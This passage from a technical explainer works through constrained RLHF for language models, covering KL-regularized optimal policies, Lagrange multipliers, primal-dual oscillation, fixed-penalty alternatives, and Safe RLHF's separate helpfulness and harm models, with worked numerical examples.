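With a KL term in the objective, we can write down exactly which policy is best for any given weights. Let $S(y)$ be the weighted sum of rewards for response $y$ to one prompt, and let $\beta$ be the KL coefficient. We want the policy that maximizes

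$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[S(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the weighted reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{S(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{S(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives $S(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

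$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. The idealized single update behind Lu and Jiang's covariance law has the same form, with the current policy in place of the reference policy.

Because exponentials multiply, the result is the same whether training adds the rewards all at once or in stages. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this to train first for helpfulness and then for safety, or the other way round. In theory, either order produces the same policy as training for both at once.

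### An example with four responses

Suppose a model can give four responses to a prompt. One component scores each response 1 or 0 for accuracy, and another scores it 1 or 0 for detail. Accurate responses tend to be detailed, so the reference policy mostly gives responses that are both or neither. The task reward is the negative KL divergence, and $\beta$ is 1.

The reference policy averages 0.5 on each component, and the developer wants accuracy to average at least 0.6. A multiplier $\mu$ on accuracy multiplies the probability of each accurate response by $e^{\mu}$ before rescaling. Accurate and inaccurate responses start with equal probability, so the new average accuracy is $e^\mu/(1+e^\mu)$. That equals 0.6 when $e^\mu = 1.5$, or $\mu \approx 0.405$.

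| | Reference policy | Floor of 0.6 on accuracy | Accuracy at 0.6 and detail at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accurate nor detailed | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Accurate only | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Detailed only | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| **Average accuracy** | **0.50** | **0.60** | **0.60** |
| **Average detail** | **0.50** | **0.56** | **0.50** |
| Multiplier on accuracy | | 0.405 | 0.62 |
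| Multiplier on detail | | | −0.37 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

Average detail rises to 0.56 even though it has no weight, because most of the responses that become more likely are both accurate and detailed. A floor of 0.5 on detail would change nothing, since the average already exceeds it and the floor's multiplier would be zero.

To keep detail at exactly 0.5, training has to penalize it. Solving for the two multipliers together gives about 0.62 for accuracy and −0.37 for detail. The weight on accuracy goes up because the penalty on detail also makes many accurate responses less likely. The policy now gives fewer responses that are both accurate and detailed (0.44 instead of 0.48) and more that are accurate only. Its KL divergence from the reference policy also rises by about 55%.

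An equality constraint is better than a floor only if exceeding the threshold does harm. If 0.5 is the proxy point for detail, a floor lets the average exceed it by 0.06, which an equality constraint prevents. The rise in µ-PPO's intent score past its threshold may have had the same cause. But if extra detail does no harm, the equality constraint adds KL divergence only to make acceptable responses rarer.

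A floor and an equality give the same multipliers and the same policy when the components conflict. If we swap the reference probabilities, so that most responses are accurate or detailed but not both, raising accuracy alone to 0.6 lowers detail to 0.44. A floor of 0.5 on detail then binds, with a multiplier of +0.37, just as an equality would. The choice therefore affects only the components that would otherwise overshoot, and a short run with floors will show which ones do.

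The example also shows why good weights are hard to guess. With the original reference probabilities, accuracy needs a weight of 0.405 if it is the only constrained component and 0.62 if detail must stay at 0.5. If both components have a threshold of 0.6, each needs a weight of only about 0.25, because raising either one helps the other. The weight on accuracy rises to 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9 and to 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99.

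### Fixed weights that give the same policy

In each column of the table, the policy is the best one for a particular pair of fixed weights. The same holds for any problem of this kind, provided that some policy exceeds all the floors at once. To see why, let $F(\pi)$ be the whole objective, including the KL term, and let

$$D(\mu) = \max_\pi \Big[F(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)\Big]$$

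This is the *dual function*, the highest value the Lagrangian can reach for given multipliers. Huang and colleagues show that it is convex, so following its slope downhill leads to its minimum. The slope with respect to $\mu_i$ is the gap $v_i - \theta_i$ under the best policy for those multipliers. Latham and Moharrami show that the dual function's curvature is the covariance of the component scores within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. In the example, accuracy starts with a variance of 0.25, so raising its average by 0.1 should take a multiplier of about $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$, close to the exact value of 0.405. The covariance between accuracy and detail is 0.15, so detail should rise by $0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.06$.

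Let $\mu^*$ be the multipliers at the minimum and $\pi^*$ the best policy for them. The slope can't be negative there, or a larger multiplier would lower $D$ further, so $\pi^*$ meets every floor. Where a multiplier is above zero, the slope must be exactly zero, so the average sits on its threshold. For any other policy $\pi$ that meets the floors,

$$F(\pi) \;\leq\; F(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i^*\,\big(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big) \;\leq\; F(\pi^*) + \sum_i \mu_i^*\,\big(v_i(\pi^*) - \theta_i\big) \;=\; F(\pi^*)$$

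The first step holds because $\pi$ meets the floors, so the sum is not negative. The second holds because $\pi^*$ is the best policy for these multipliers. The last holds because either the multiplier or the gap is zero in each term of the sum, so every term is zero. Therefore, no acceptable policy beats $\pi^*$. We could also have found $\pi^*$ by maximizing an ordinary weighted sum with the weights fixed at $\mu^*$.

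With a KL term, then, fixed weights can reach any policy that constraints can. The advantage of constraints is that the developer can set targets for the averages and let an algorithm find the weights. The targets may also be easier to justify, because a proxy point has a meaning, while it is hard to say why a component should have a weight of 0.62.

The algorithm can find the weights before training. Huang and colleagues sample responses from the reference policy, score them, and use the scores to find the weights that minimize the dual function. They then train the language model once with those weights fixed. In one illustration, they used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The search has only one unknown per constraint, and the developer can reuse the same scores to try other thresholds.

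Latham and Moharrami tried a similar calculation on about 74,000 prompts with two candidate responses each. They maximized a learned safety score while requiring the average learned helpfulness score to be at least 70% of the way from the reference average to the best possible average. The resulting policy's average helpfulness fell 0.0006 short of this floor on the training prompts and met it on 7,000 test prompts. The same learned models were used for the calculation and the evaluation, and the policy only chose between existing responses. The experiment shows that the weights are easy to compute in a small problem, but it doesn't test whether a trained language model would reach the same averages.

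### Why fixing the multipliers can still fail

Moskovitz and colleagues say that training with weights fixed at the optimal multipliers is not guaranteed to reach the *saddle point*, the combination of policy and multipliers that solves the constrained problem. They cite an argument by Szepesvári about problems without a KL term.

The All-PPO problem returns in that setting. At the optimal multiplier, many policies have the same weighted reward, and only some meet the constraint. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, any strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings, including always playing rock. But Bob could exploit any uneven mixture by changing his own strategy, so only the even mixture is an equilibrium. Similarly, training a policy on fixed weights doesn't favor the mixture that satisfies the constraint.

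A KL term removes the ties by making the best policy for any given weights unique, as the derivation showed. At the optimal multipliers, that policy must be the solution to the constrained problem. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO both use the negative KL divergence as their task reward, so Szepesvári's objection does not apply to their ideal versions.

The proof compares all possible distributions over responses, but training adjusts the parameters of a network. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that the objective is no longer concave in those parameters, so training may stop at a policy that is not the best one for its weights. A run may also end before it reaches the best policy, because weights that are right for the final policy can be too small to raise a lagging component in the time available. A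 multiplier that keeps growing while the component is below its threshold would raise it faster. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that µ-PPO and ξ-PPO did well because training adjusted the policy and the weights together, but they did not test this against training with the final multipliers fixed from the start.

In the *ReLOAD* experiments, agents with fixed multipliers did worse on several simulated control tasks, such as walking while keeping below a height limit. These results are weak evidence about language models. The fixed values were averages of the final multipliers from earlier runs that had oscillated, so they may not have been optimal, and the tasks had no reference policy to stay close to.

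Small errors in the weights matter more when the KL coefficient is small. If half of the reference policy's responses pass a component and the target average is 0.6, the right weight is $0.405\beta$. A weight that is 0.05 too high raises the average to 0.61 when $\beta$ is 1, but to more than 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.01. With a very small coefficient, the policy's behavior is almost as all-or-nothing as it would be without a KL term, so a developer who fixes the weights in advance would need to know them very precisely.

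*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) offers a way to use a fixed weight without knowing the exact multiplier. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the violation and removes the penalty entirely once the policy meets the constraint. For a floor, the objective becomes

$$F(\pi) - c\,\max\big(0,\ \theta - v(\pi)\big)$$

In the four-response example, any $c$ above 0.405 gives an average accuracy of exactly 0.6, because raising accuracy improves the objective up to the threshold but not beyond it. With $c$ at 0.2, average accuracy would reach only 0.55. The developer therefore only needs to make $c$ large enough. However, the penalty switches on and off abruptly at the threshold, so if estimates of the average are noisy, training may keep jumping between having the penalty on and off.

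Computing the multipliers in advance also requires a reference policy that already produces some good responses. If only one response in a thousand passes a component, about 88% of prompts will have no passing response among 128 samples, and the scores will give little information about how much weight the component needs. As training makes passing responses more common, the policy's own samples provide a better estimate of the right weight.

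## Updating the weights while the model trains

The right weights depend on how the policy responds to them, so training can adjust the weights as it goes. *Primal-dual training* alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy under the current Lagrange multipliers. The second raises a component's multiplier when the component is below its floor and lowers it when the component is above. This second update is usually called *dual ascent*, although in a maximization problem it descends the dual function.

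### One training step

Moskovitz and colleagues give pseudocode for a step of this kind:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts (1,280 in the dialogue experiment).
2. Each component scores every response, and the KL term supplies the task reward.
3. PPO computes one advantage for the task reward and one for each component, each with its own value function.
4. The current multipliers combine these advantages into one *mixed advantage* per token, which PPO uses to update the policy.
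5. Each multiplier moves in proportion to its constraint violation, the gap between the threshold and the component's average.

For floors, the simplest forms of steps 4 and 5 are

$$A = A_0 + \sum_i \mu_i A_i, \qquad \mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu_i + s\,(\theta_i - v_i)\big)$$

where $A_0$ is the advantage on the task reward, $A_i$ the advantage on component $i$, and $s$ the multipliers' learning rate. A single value function for the weighted total would have to relearn its predictions whenever the multipliers changed, even if the policy stayed the same. Separate value functions avoid this. GRPO has no value function, so a developer can weight and add the rewards before computing each group's mean and standard deviation. Dividing each component by its own standard deviation first would change the effective weights from prompt to prompt.

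### An overshoot in five updates

In the earlier four-response example, half of the reference policy's responses are accurate, the KL coefficient is 1, and a floor of 0.6 on accuracy requires a multiplier of 0.405. The best policy for any multiplier $\mu$ gives accurate responses with log odds of $\mu$. Suppose each policy update moves the log odds halfway to $\mu$, and the multiplier starts at 0.40 with a learning rate of 4.

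| Update | Average accuracy in the batch | Floor minus average | Multiplier used | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.55 | +0.050 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.022 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.68 | −0.079 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.096 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The run starts with almost exactly the right multiplier and still overshoots. Accuracy is low at first only because the policy has not yet had time to respond, but the rule raises the multiplier. By the time accuracy passes the floor, the multiplier is about two and a half times too large. The next update cuts it to zero, and by the eighth batch accuracy is back below the floor, at 0.56.

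With the multiplier fixed at 0.405, accuracy would have reached 0.59 by the fourth batch and never exceeded 0.6. The adaptive multiplier reaches that accuracy sooner and doesn't require knowing the value 0.405 in advance, but it overshoots because the policy takes time to respond to changes in the multiplier. If training found the best policy for each multiplier before updating the multiplier again, the same learning rate would take it from 0 to 0.405 in two updates.

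### The KL coefficient is already a multiplier

The rule that many PPO implementations use to adjust the KL coefficient $\beta$ after each batch is

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + \eta e)$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. As Moskovitz and colleagues point out, the coefficient acts as the Lagrange multiplier for a ceiling on the KL divergence. Their runs started it at 0.2 with a target of 0.5. If the divergence reaches 0.8, it is 60% over the target, but the clip treats it as 20% over. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.204, and it would take about 35 such updates to double.

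The clip keeps one unusual batch from changing the coefficient much. It also makes the rule respond more evenly to divergence above and below the target, since the divergence can exceed the target by any multiple but can never fall more than 100% below it. Because the rule multiplies the coefficient instead of adding to it, the coefficient can't become negative, but it also can't reach zero, even though a multiplier should be zero when its constraint is satisfied.

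### Keeping the multipliers steady

Noisy scores and a changing policy can make raw multipliers jump around, so Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through a sigmoid, which keeps its weight between 0 and 1. With $N$ constraints, the mixed advantage becomes

$$A = \Big(N - \sum_i \sigma(\mu_i)\Big) A_0 + \sum_i \sigma(\mu_i)\, A_i$$

The weights always add up to $N$, so a large violation shifts weight away from the task reward without making the whole update larger. Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.2 on the task reward, +0.5 on METEOR and −0.3 on intent. If the weights are 0.9 for the task reward, 0.8 for METEOR and 0.3 for intent, the mixed advantage is +0.13 and the token becomes more likely. If the METEOR and intent weights are swapped, the mixed advantage is −0.27 and the token becomes less likely. Equality constraints also need negative weights, so their weights are computed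 with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1.

The bound can also prevent training from meeting a threshold it could otherwise reach. With two floors, if one component is safely above its threshold and has a weight near 0, the other component's weight can rise to at most 1, and the task reward's weight is then also 1. In the four-response example, meeting an accuracy floor of 0.9 requires accuracy to have 2.2 times the weight of the KL term, so training would stop short of the floor. Scaling up the accuracy reward would solve the problem.

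Bounded multipliers also tend to get stuck near their limits. An optimizer with high momentum keeps moving a multiplier in the old direction after the violation has changed sign, so Moskovitz and colleagues set momentum to only 0.1. Their update also includes the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at 0.95. A multiplier therefore responds to the same violation about five times more slowly at 0.95 than at 0.5.

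The method measures constraint violations from the rewards that responses actually earned, because value functions are inaccurate early in training. If a reward has a floor of 0.6 and its real average is 0.50, a value function that predicts an average of 0.62 will make the multiplier fall when it should rise.

The noisier the averages, the smaller the multipliers' learning rate has to be. For a pass-or-fail component that averages 0.6, the average of 64 responses has a standard error of 0.06, while the average of 1,280 has one of 0.014. A gap of 0.02 is therefore hard to distinguish from noise in a small batch. The developer should either measure violations on the full batch or use a learning rate small enough that errors cancel over many updates.

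### Why the multipliers keep swinging

Even without noise, the two updates can circle the solution. The simplest example has two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the objective $xy$. One update changes $x$ to increase the objective, and the other changes $y$ to decrease it. With step size $\alpha$, the new values are $x + \alpha y$ and $y - \alpha x$, so

$$(x+\alpha y)^2 + (y-\alpha x)^2 = (1+\alpha^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

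The solution is at zero, but each step increases the distance from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. Li and colleagues use the general version of this example to show why primal-dual training may not converge.

For an idealized constrained problem, standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the policies and multipliers over the run approaches the solution. One result that Moskovitz and colleagues cite bounds the constraint violation by a constant divided by $K^{1/4}$ after $K$ updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. The average policy is a mixture, so using it would mean choosing one of the saved policies at random for each response. Developers instead deploy a single policy, usually the last one, which can be at any point in the cycle. A guarantee of *last-iterate convergence*, in which the final policy itself approaches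 the solution, is therefore more useful.

A KL term dampens the cycle by pulling the policy back toward the reference. In the accuracy example, we can work out by how much. Near the solution, the swings shrink only if

$$s \times \text{variance of the component} < \beta$$

The variance is 0.24 at an average of 0.6, so the learning rate has to be below about 4.2 for the swings to shrink. The table's learning rate of 4 shrinks them by only about 1% per update. A learning rate of 1 would shrink them by 21%, while a learning rate of 5 would enlarge them by 5%. This condition also helps explain why swings tend to be worst for thresholds in the middle of a component's range. The variance of a pass-or-fail score is 0.25 at an average of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at an average of 0.95.

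Oscillation appears in the training logs as a regular delay between a multiplier and its component. The multiplier grows while the component is below the floor, so it peaks as the component rises past the floor. The component peaks about a quarter of a cycle later. Random noise doesn't produce this regular delay. As with All-PPO, the cycle may be visible only in plots of single runs. In All-PPO's example run, the plotted bounded intent multiplier ranges from −0.75 to 1, nearly the whole range tanh allows.

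### Reacting to the trend

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest remedy, but training then takes longer to correct violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed another in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Their idea comes from control engineering, where a PID controller combines three signals. In the usual form, with $g_t = \theta - v_t$ as the violation at update $t$, the multiplier on a floor would be

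$$\mu_t = \max\Big(0,\ K_I \sum_{k\le t} g_k + K_P\, g_t + K_D\,(g_t - g_{t-1})\Big)$$

The constants $K_I$, $K_P$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Ordinary dual ascent uses only the $K_I$ term, the running sum of past violations, so the multiplier stays high until enough negative violations have accumulated to cancel the earlier positive ones. The $K_P$ term responds to the current violation and the $K_D$ term to its latest change. If accuracy is still below the floor but rising fast, the $K_D$ term is negative and starts lowering the multiplier before accuracy overshoots the floor. The two extra terms add two constants to tune, and the $K_D$ term amplifies noise between batches.

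Optimistic methods instead predict the next violation from the last two. If the violation was 0.10 and is now 0.05, the prediction is 0.00. The version Li and colleagues used in their language-model experiment replaces $g_t$ in the multiplier update with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

At the third update in the table, the corrected violation is $2(-0.022) - 0.050 = -0.095$. It lowers the multiplier from 1.00 to 0.62, whereas the ordinary rule lowers it only to 0.91. With the correction at every update, accuracy in the same run would peak at 0.66 instead of 0.70. Over a run, the corrected violations add up to approximately the sum of the ordinary violations, with the latest one counted twice. Apart from the multiplier's limit at zero, the correction therefore works like a PID controller with equal weights on the proportional and integral terms and none on the derivative term.

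### The optimistic method in theory and practice

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to both the policy and the multipliers. In each iteration, their method predicts a new policy and new multipliers, then goes back to where the iteration began and takes the real step. They prove that, for an idealized policy that can represent any distribution over responses, the distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin, that the rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability.

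For a neural network, the guarantee is weaker. The proof also requires that small parameter changes cause only limited changes in log probability. The policy approaches a neighborhood of the solution, and the size of that neighborhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability of a response. This minimum is extremely small for long responses. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a million, a response of 100 such tokens has a probability of $10^{-600}$. The guarantee may therefore be very loose for a real language model.

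Their toy problem has two responses. The first earns 1 point but may have a probability of at most 0.3, and the second earns nothing. The KL coefficient is 0.05. The reference policy already gives the first response a probability of 0.3, so the reference policy is the solution. Both updates use a step size of 0.6. The optimistic method settled on the solution, while the ordinary method kept oscillating. The damping condition predicts this oscillation if the ordinary method updates the policy and multiplier at the same time, since 0.6 times the variance of 0.21 is 0.126, more than twice the KL coefficient.

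The language-model experiment trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. It updated the policy with ordinary PPO and used the optimistic correction only for the multiplier, so it tested a simpler method than the one in the proof. Training with the correction satisfied the safety constraint and kept helpfulness scores competitive, while ordinary primal-dual training ended with worse safety. On test prompts, the model trained with the correction scored higher on both helpfulness and safety.

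Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that the correction tolerates a learning rate that is too high, but not that it beats an ordinary multiplier with a well-chosen rate. The same two learned models also provided both the training signal and the test scores. Still, the correction is easy to try because it only requires storing one earlier violation per constraint.

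### A fixed penalty that switches on and off

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF) uses a fixed penalty instead of learning a multiplier. It weights average harm by a fixed coefficient in updates where that average exceeds the limit, and ignores harm in the others. If the right multiplier is 3 and the coefficient is 30, applying the penalty in about a tenth of the updates has roughly the same average effect as applying the multiplier in all of them.

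The paper proves that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the coefficient is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the coefficient would have to be at least 1,000. The proof assumes that the average reward is not negative. If rewards can range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the same argument requires a coefficient twice as large. The result covers only average harm under the best policy, which training may not find.

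CS-RLHF also replaces the *cost model*, the learned model that scores harm. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with an adaptive multiplier, trains its cost model partly on comparisons between responses. CS-RLHF uses a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. Because the method changes two things, the paper tests each combination and reports the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe.

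| Cost model | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| CS-RLHF | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The fixed penalty adds 6.3 points with the old cost model and 18.3 with the new one. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful also rose more with the new model, from 65.6% to 90.3%, than with the old one, from 59.2% to 63.0%. How well the penalty works seems to depend heavily on the harm score. The gains may be smaller on prompts from other sources, because the test prompts came from the paper's own dataset, which also supplied the classifier's training examples.

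In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human evaluators judged CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. They judged CS-RLHF's response more helpful 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times. These results reflect the combined effect of both changes.

The paper also compares an adaptive coefficient between 3 and 10 with a fixed coefficient of 30. With the adaptive coefficient, nearly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) scored as safe. With the fixed one, all did, but many responses became much less helpful. The comparison can't separate the effect of fixing the coefficient from the effect of making it at least three times larger.

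In theory, a large coefficient should not reduce helpfulness once average harm is below the limit, but training estimates that average from a batch. If the true average is exactly at the limit, about half of the batches will exceed it by chance, and each will trigger the full penalty. A coefficient of 30 then has an average weight of about 15, which keeps pushing harm down even though the policy already complies. This may partly explain the lost helpfulness. Larger batches would reduce the problem, as would a coefficient only moderately above the multiplier that an adaptive run settles at.

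### When one multiplier moves another component

With several constraints, each multiplier responds to its own component but also affects the other components. A small increase in one component's multiplier changes another component's average by the covariance of the two components times the increase, divided by $\beta$. This effect follows from the curvature of the dual function.

In the four-response example, accuracy and detail each have a variance of 0.25, their covariance is 0.15 and $\beta$ is 1. Suppose both have a floor of 0.6 and currently average 0.5. If we consider each one separately, its multiplier should rise by $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$. But raising both by 0.4 lifts each average by $0.4 \times (0.25 + 0.15) = 0.16$, which overshoots the required gain by 60%. To find the right changes $a$ and $b$, we have to solve both equations together:

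$$0.25a + 0.15b = 0.1, \qquad 0.15a + 0.25b = 0.1$$

The solution is a multiplier of 0.25 for each component, the same weight given earlier for this pair of thresholds. If the components conflict, with a covariance of −0.15, then to reach 0.6 on both, the multipliers must be about 1, four times as large as when the components agree.

Strong correlation also makes the multipliers slow to settle. In this example, the curvature is 0.40 when the multipliers rise together and 0.10 when one rises and the other falls. Even if training finds the best policy after every multiplier update, a learning rate of 2.5 corrects the shared error in about one update but removes only a quarter of the remaining imbalance per update. If two components are nearly duplicates, many pairs of multipliers give almost the same policy, and the logs may show one multiplier drifting up while the other drifts down. Merging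 such components is usually simpler.

A developer could estimate the covariances from the current batch and solve these equations at each update. The estimates are noisy, so it would be safer to add a small constant to each variance and move only part of the way toward the solution. Latham and Moharrami prove that the final multiplier converges for a single constraint and note that their rates don't carry over to several constraints.

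The same curvature can guide the choice of learning rate. For one constraint, they set the learning rate to 1 divided by an upper limit on the curvature. A pass-or-fail score has a variance of at most 0.25, so with a KL coefficient of 1 the learning rate is 4, as in the table. The rule assumes that training finds the best policy for each multiplier, which is why it didn't prevent the overshoot in the table. It can also make the learning rate far too small. In their experiment on safety data, a simpler worst-case limit would have given a learning rate of about 0.00002, so they used larger steps that shrank as the violation shrank.

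### A multiplier that never stops rising

If no policy can meet a threshold, the violation stays positive and dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier. With a sigmoid, the weight levels off near 1 while the raw multiplier keeps growing, so the developer should log both. When none of the floors in the mixed advantage can be met, all the component weights approach 1 and the weight on the task reward, $N - \sum_i\sigma(\mu_i)$, approaches zero. This explains why training ignored the KL term when Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds 10% too high.

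A large multiplier is not proof that a threshold is impossible. Latham and Moharrami derive a limit on how large the right multiplier can be. If some policy exceeds the floor by a margin $\rho$, then

$$\mu^* \le \frac{\text{best objective without the floor} - \text{that policy's objective}}{\rho}$$

In the four-response example, a policy that is always accurate has a KL divergence of 0.69 and exceeds an accuracy floor of 0.6 by 0.4, so the right multiplier is at most $0.69/0.4 = 1.7$. With a floor of 0.99, the margin is only 0.01 and the limit rises to 69, far above the right multiplier of 4.6. The limit exists only if the floor is reachable, so a multiplier that stays well above its limit suggests that the policy is failing to learn.

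When a component stays below its threshold, the curve of its average score helps identify the cause. If the average is still rising, training may just need more time. If it is flat because almost no response passes, the component's advantages are close to zero, so a larger weight changes little. The model then needs easier prompts, partial credit or examples of good responses. If two components take turns falling short while both multipliers climb, the model may be able to meet either threshold but not both at once.

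The most direct check is to train on the failing component alone and see whether it reaches its threshold. For several components, the developer can train on whichever is furthest below its threshold at the time, to test whether the policy can meet all the thresholds at once. These runs can show that the thresholds are reachable, but failure may only mean that training did not find the right policy. One of Latham and Moharrami's algorithms starts with a similar check, and it stops and reports failure if it can't find a policy that exceeds the threshold by more than the estimation error.

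If the thresholds are too high, the developer has to lower one, retrain the component's scorer or accept a shortfall with a capped multiplier. If policy sets the limit, the only option may be to change the model or its data. After changing any threshold, the developer should reset the raw multiplier to a moderate value. Suppose a component stayed 0.02 below its floor for 200 updates with a learning rate of 4, so that its multiplier grew by 16. If the developer then lowers the floor so that the component exceeds it by 0.05, the multiplier falls by only 0.2 per update. It takes another 80 updates to reverse the growth, and during that time the multiplier keeps pushing the component further above its new threshold.

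## Maximizing helpfulness under a limit on harm

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of a Lagrange multiplier in language model training. It maximizes a learned helpfulness score under a single constraint, which is that the average of a learned harm score stays below a limit. The developers choose that limit as a matter of policy.

### Two judgments instead of one

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other starts to lay out a plan. The plan follows the instruction better and the refusal is safer, so an annotator who has to give one overall preference must decide how much weight to give each quality. Annotators will weigh the two qualities differently, so their labels will mix opinions about the responses with opinions about the trade-off.

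Dai and colleagues had 70 annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime. The annotators then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Separate labels improved agreement, but it was still low, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. In the researchers' quality checks, approval was at least 90% for the separate labels and below 80% for the overall ones. Ordinary PPO on the overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The two approaches used different labels and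 different training methods, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Scores learned only from comparisons have no natural zero, so the *cost model* in Safe RLHF uses the safe and unsafe labels to fix one. For a pair in which $y_a$ is more harmful than $y_b$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_a)-C(y_b)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(y_a)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(y_b)\big)$$

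where $C$ is the cost and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, as if each response were also compared with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary.

Suppose $y_a$ is unsafe with a cost of 2 and $y_b$ is safe with a cost of −1. The loss is 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, but the safe response now has a cost of 4 and the loss rises to 4.07.

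When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the harm rankings alone, it ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, but its scores matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. Their first-round cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and matched 95.6% of the labels. They also tried a plain safety classifier as the cost signal, which improved harmlessness much less. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the opposite result with a classifier trained on its own data, so the benefit of including rankings may depend on the labels.

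### The objective and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they constrain the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. After each batch, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes according to

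$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C} + d)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. It also makes a large multiplier react faster than a small one. If the average cost stays 2 points above the limit and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the multiplier takes about 40 updates to go from 1 to 5 but about 450 to go from 0.1 to 1. A multiplier that has fallen very low would therefore respond slowly if harm returned. The whole first-round run lasted only about 300 steps.

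The policy update divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, so the weights on helpfulness and cost always add up to 1. When $\lambda$ is 4, helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and cost 0.8. The KL penalty appears in both signals, so its weight stays at $\beta$. The penalty therefore becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong relative to helpfulness, and raising $\lambda$ pushes the policy toward the reference policy as well as away from harm.

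### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it over three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they sampled responses from the latest model, had annotators label them, and trained a new reward model, cost model and policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model with adversarial prompts (red-teaming) and added the ones that worked to the prompt set.

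| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Multiplier's starting value | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The cost model's accuracy fell by about ten points once red-teaming began, perhaps because the remaining harmful responses were harder to recognize.

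On an evaluation set the researchers assembled, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, which turns wins and losses into scores.

| Gain from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Human evaluators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
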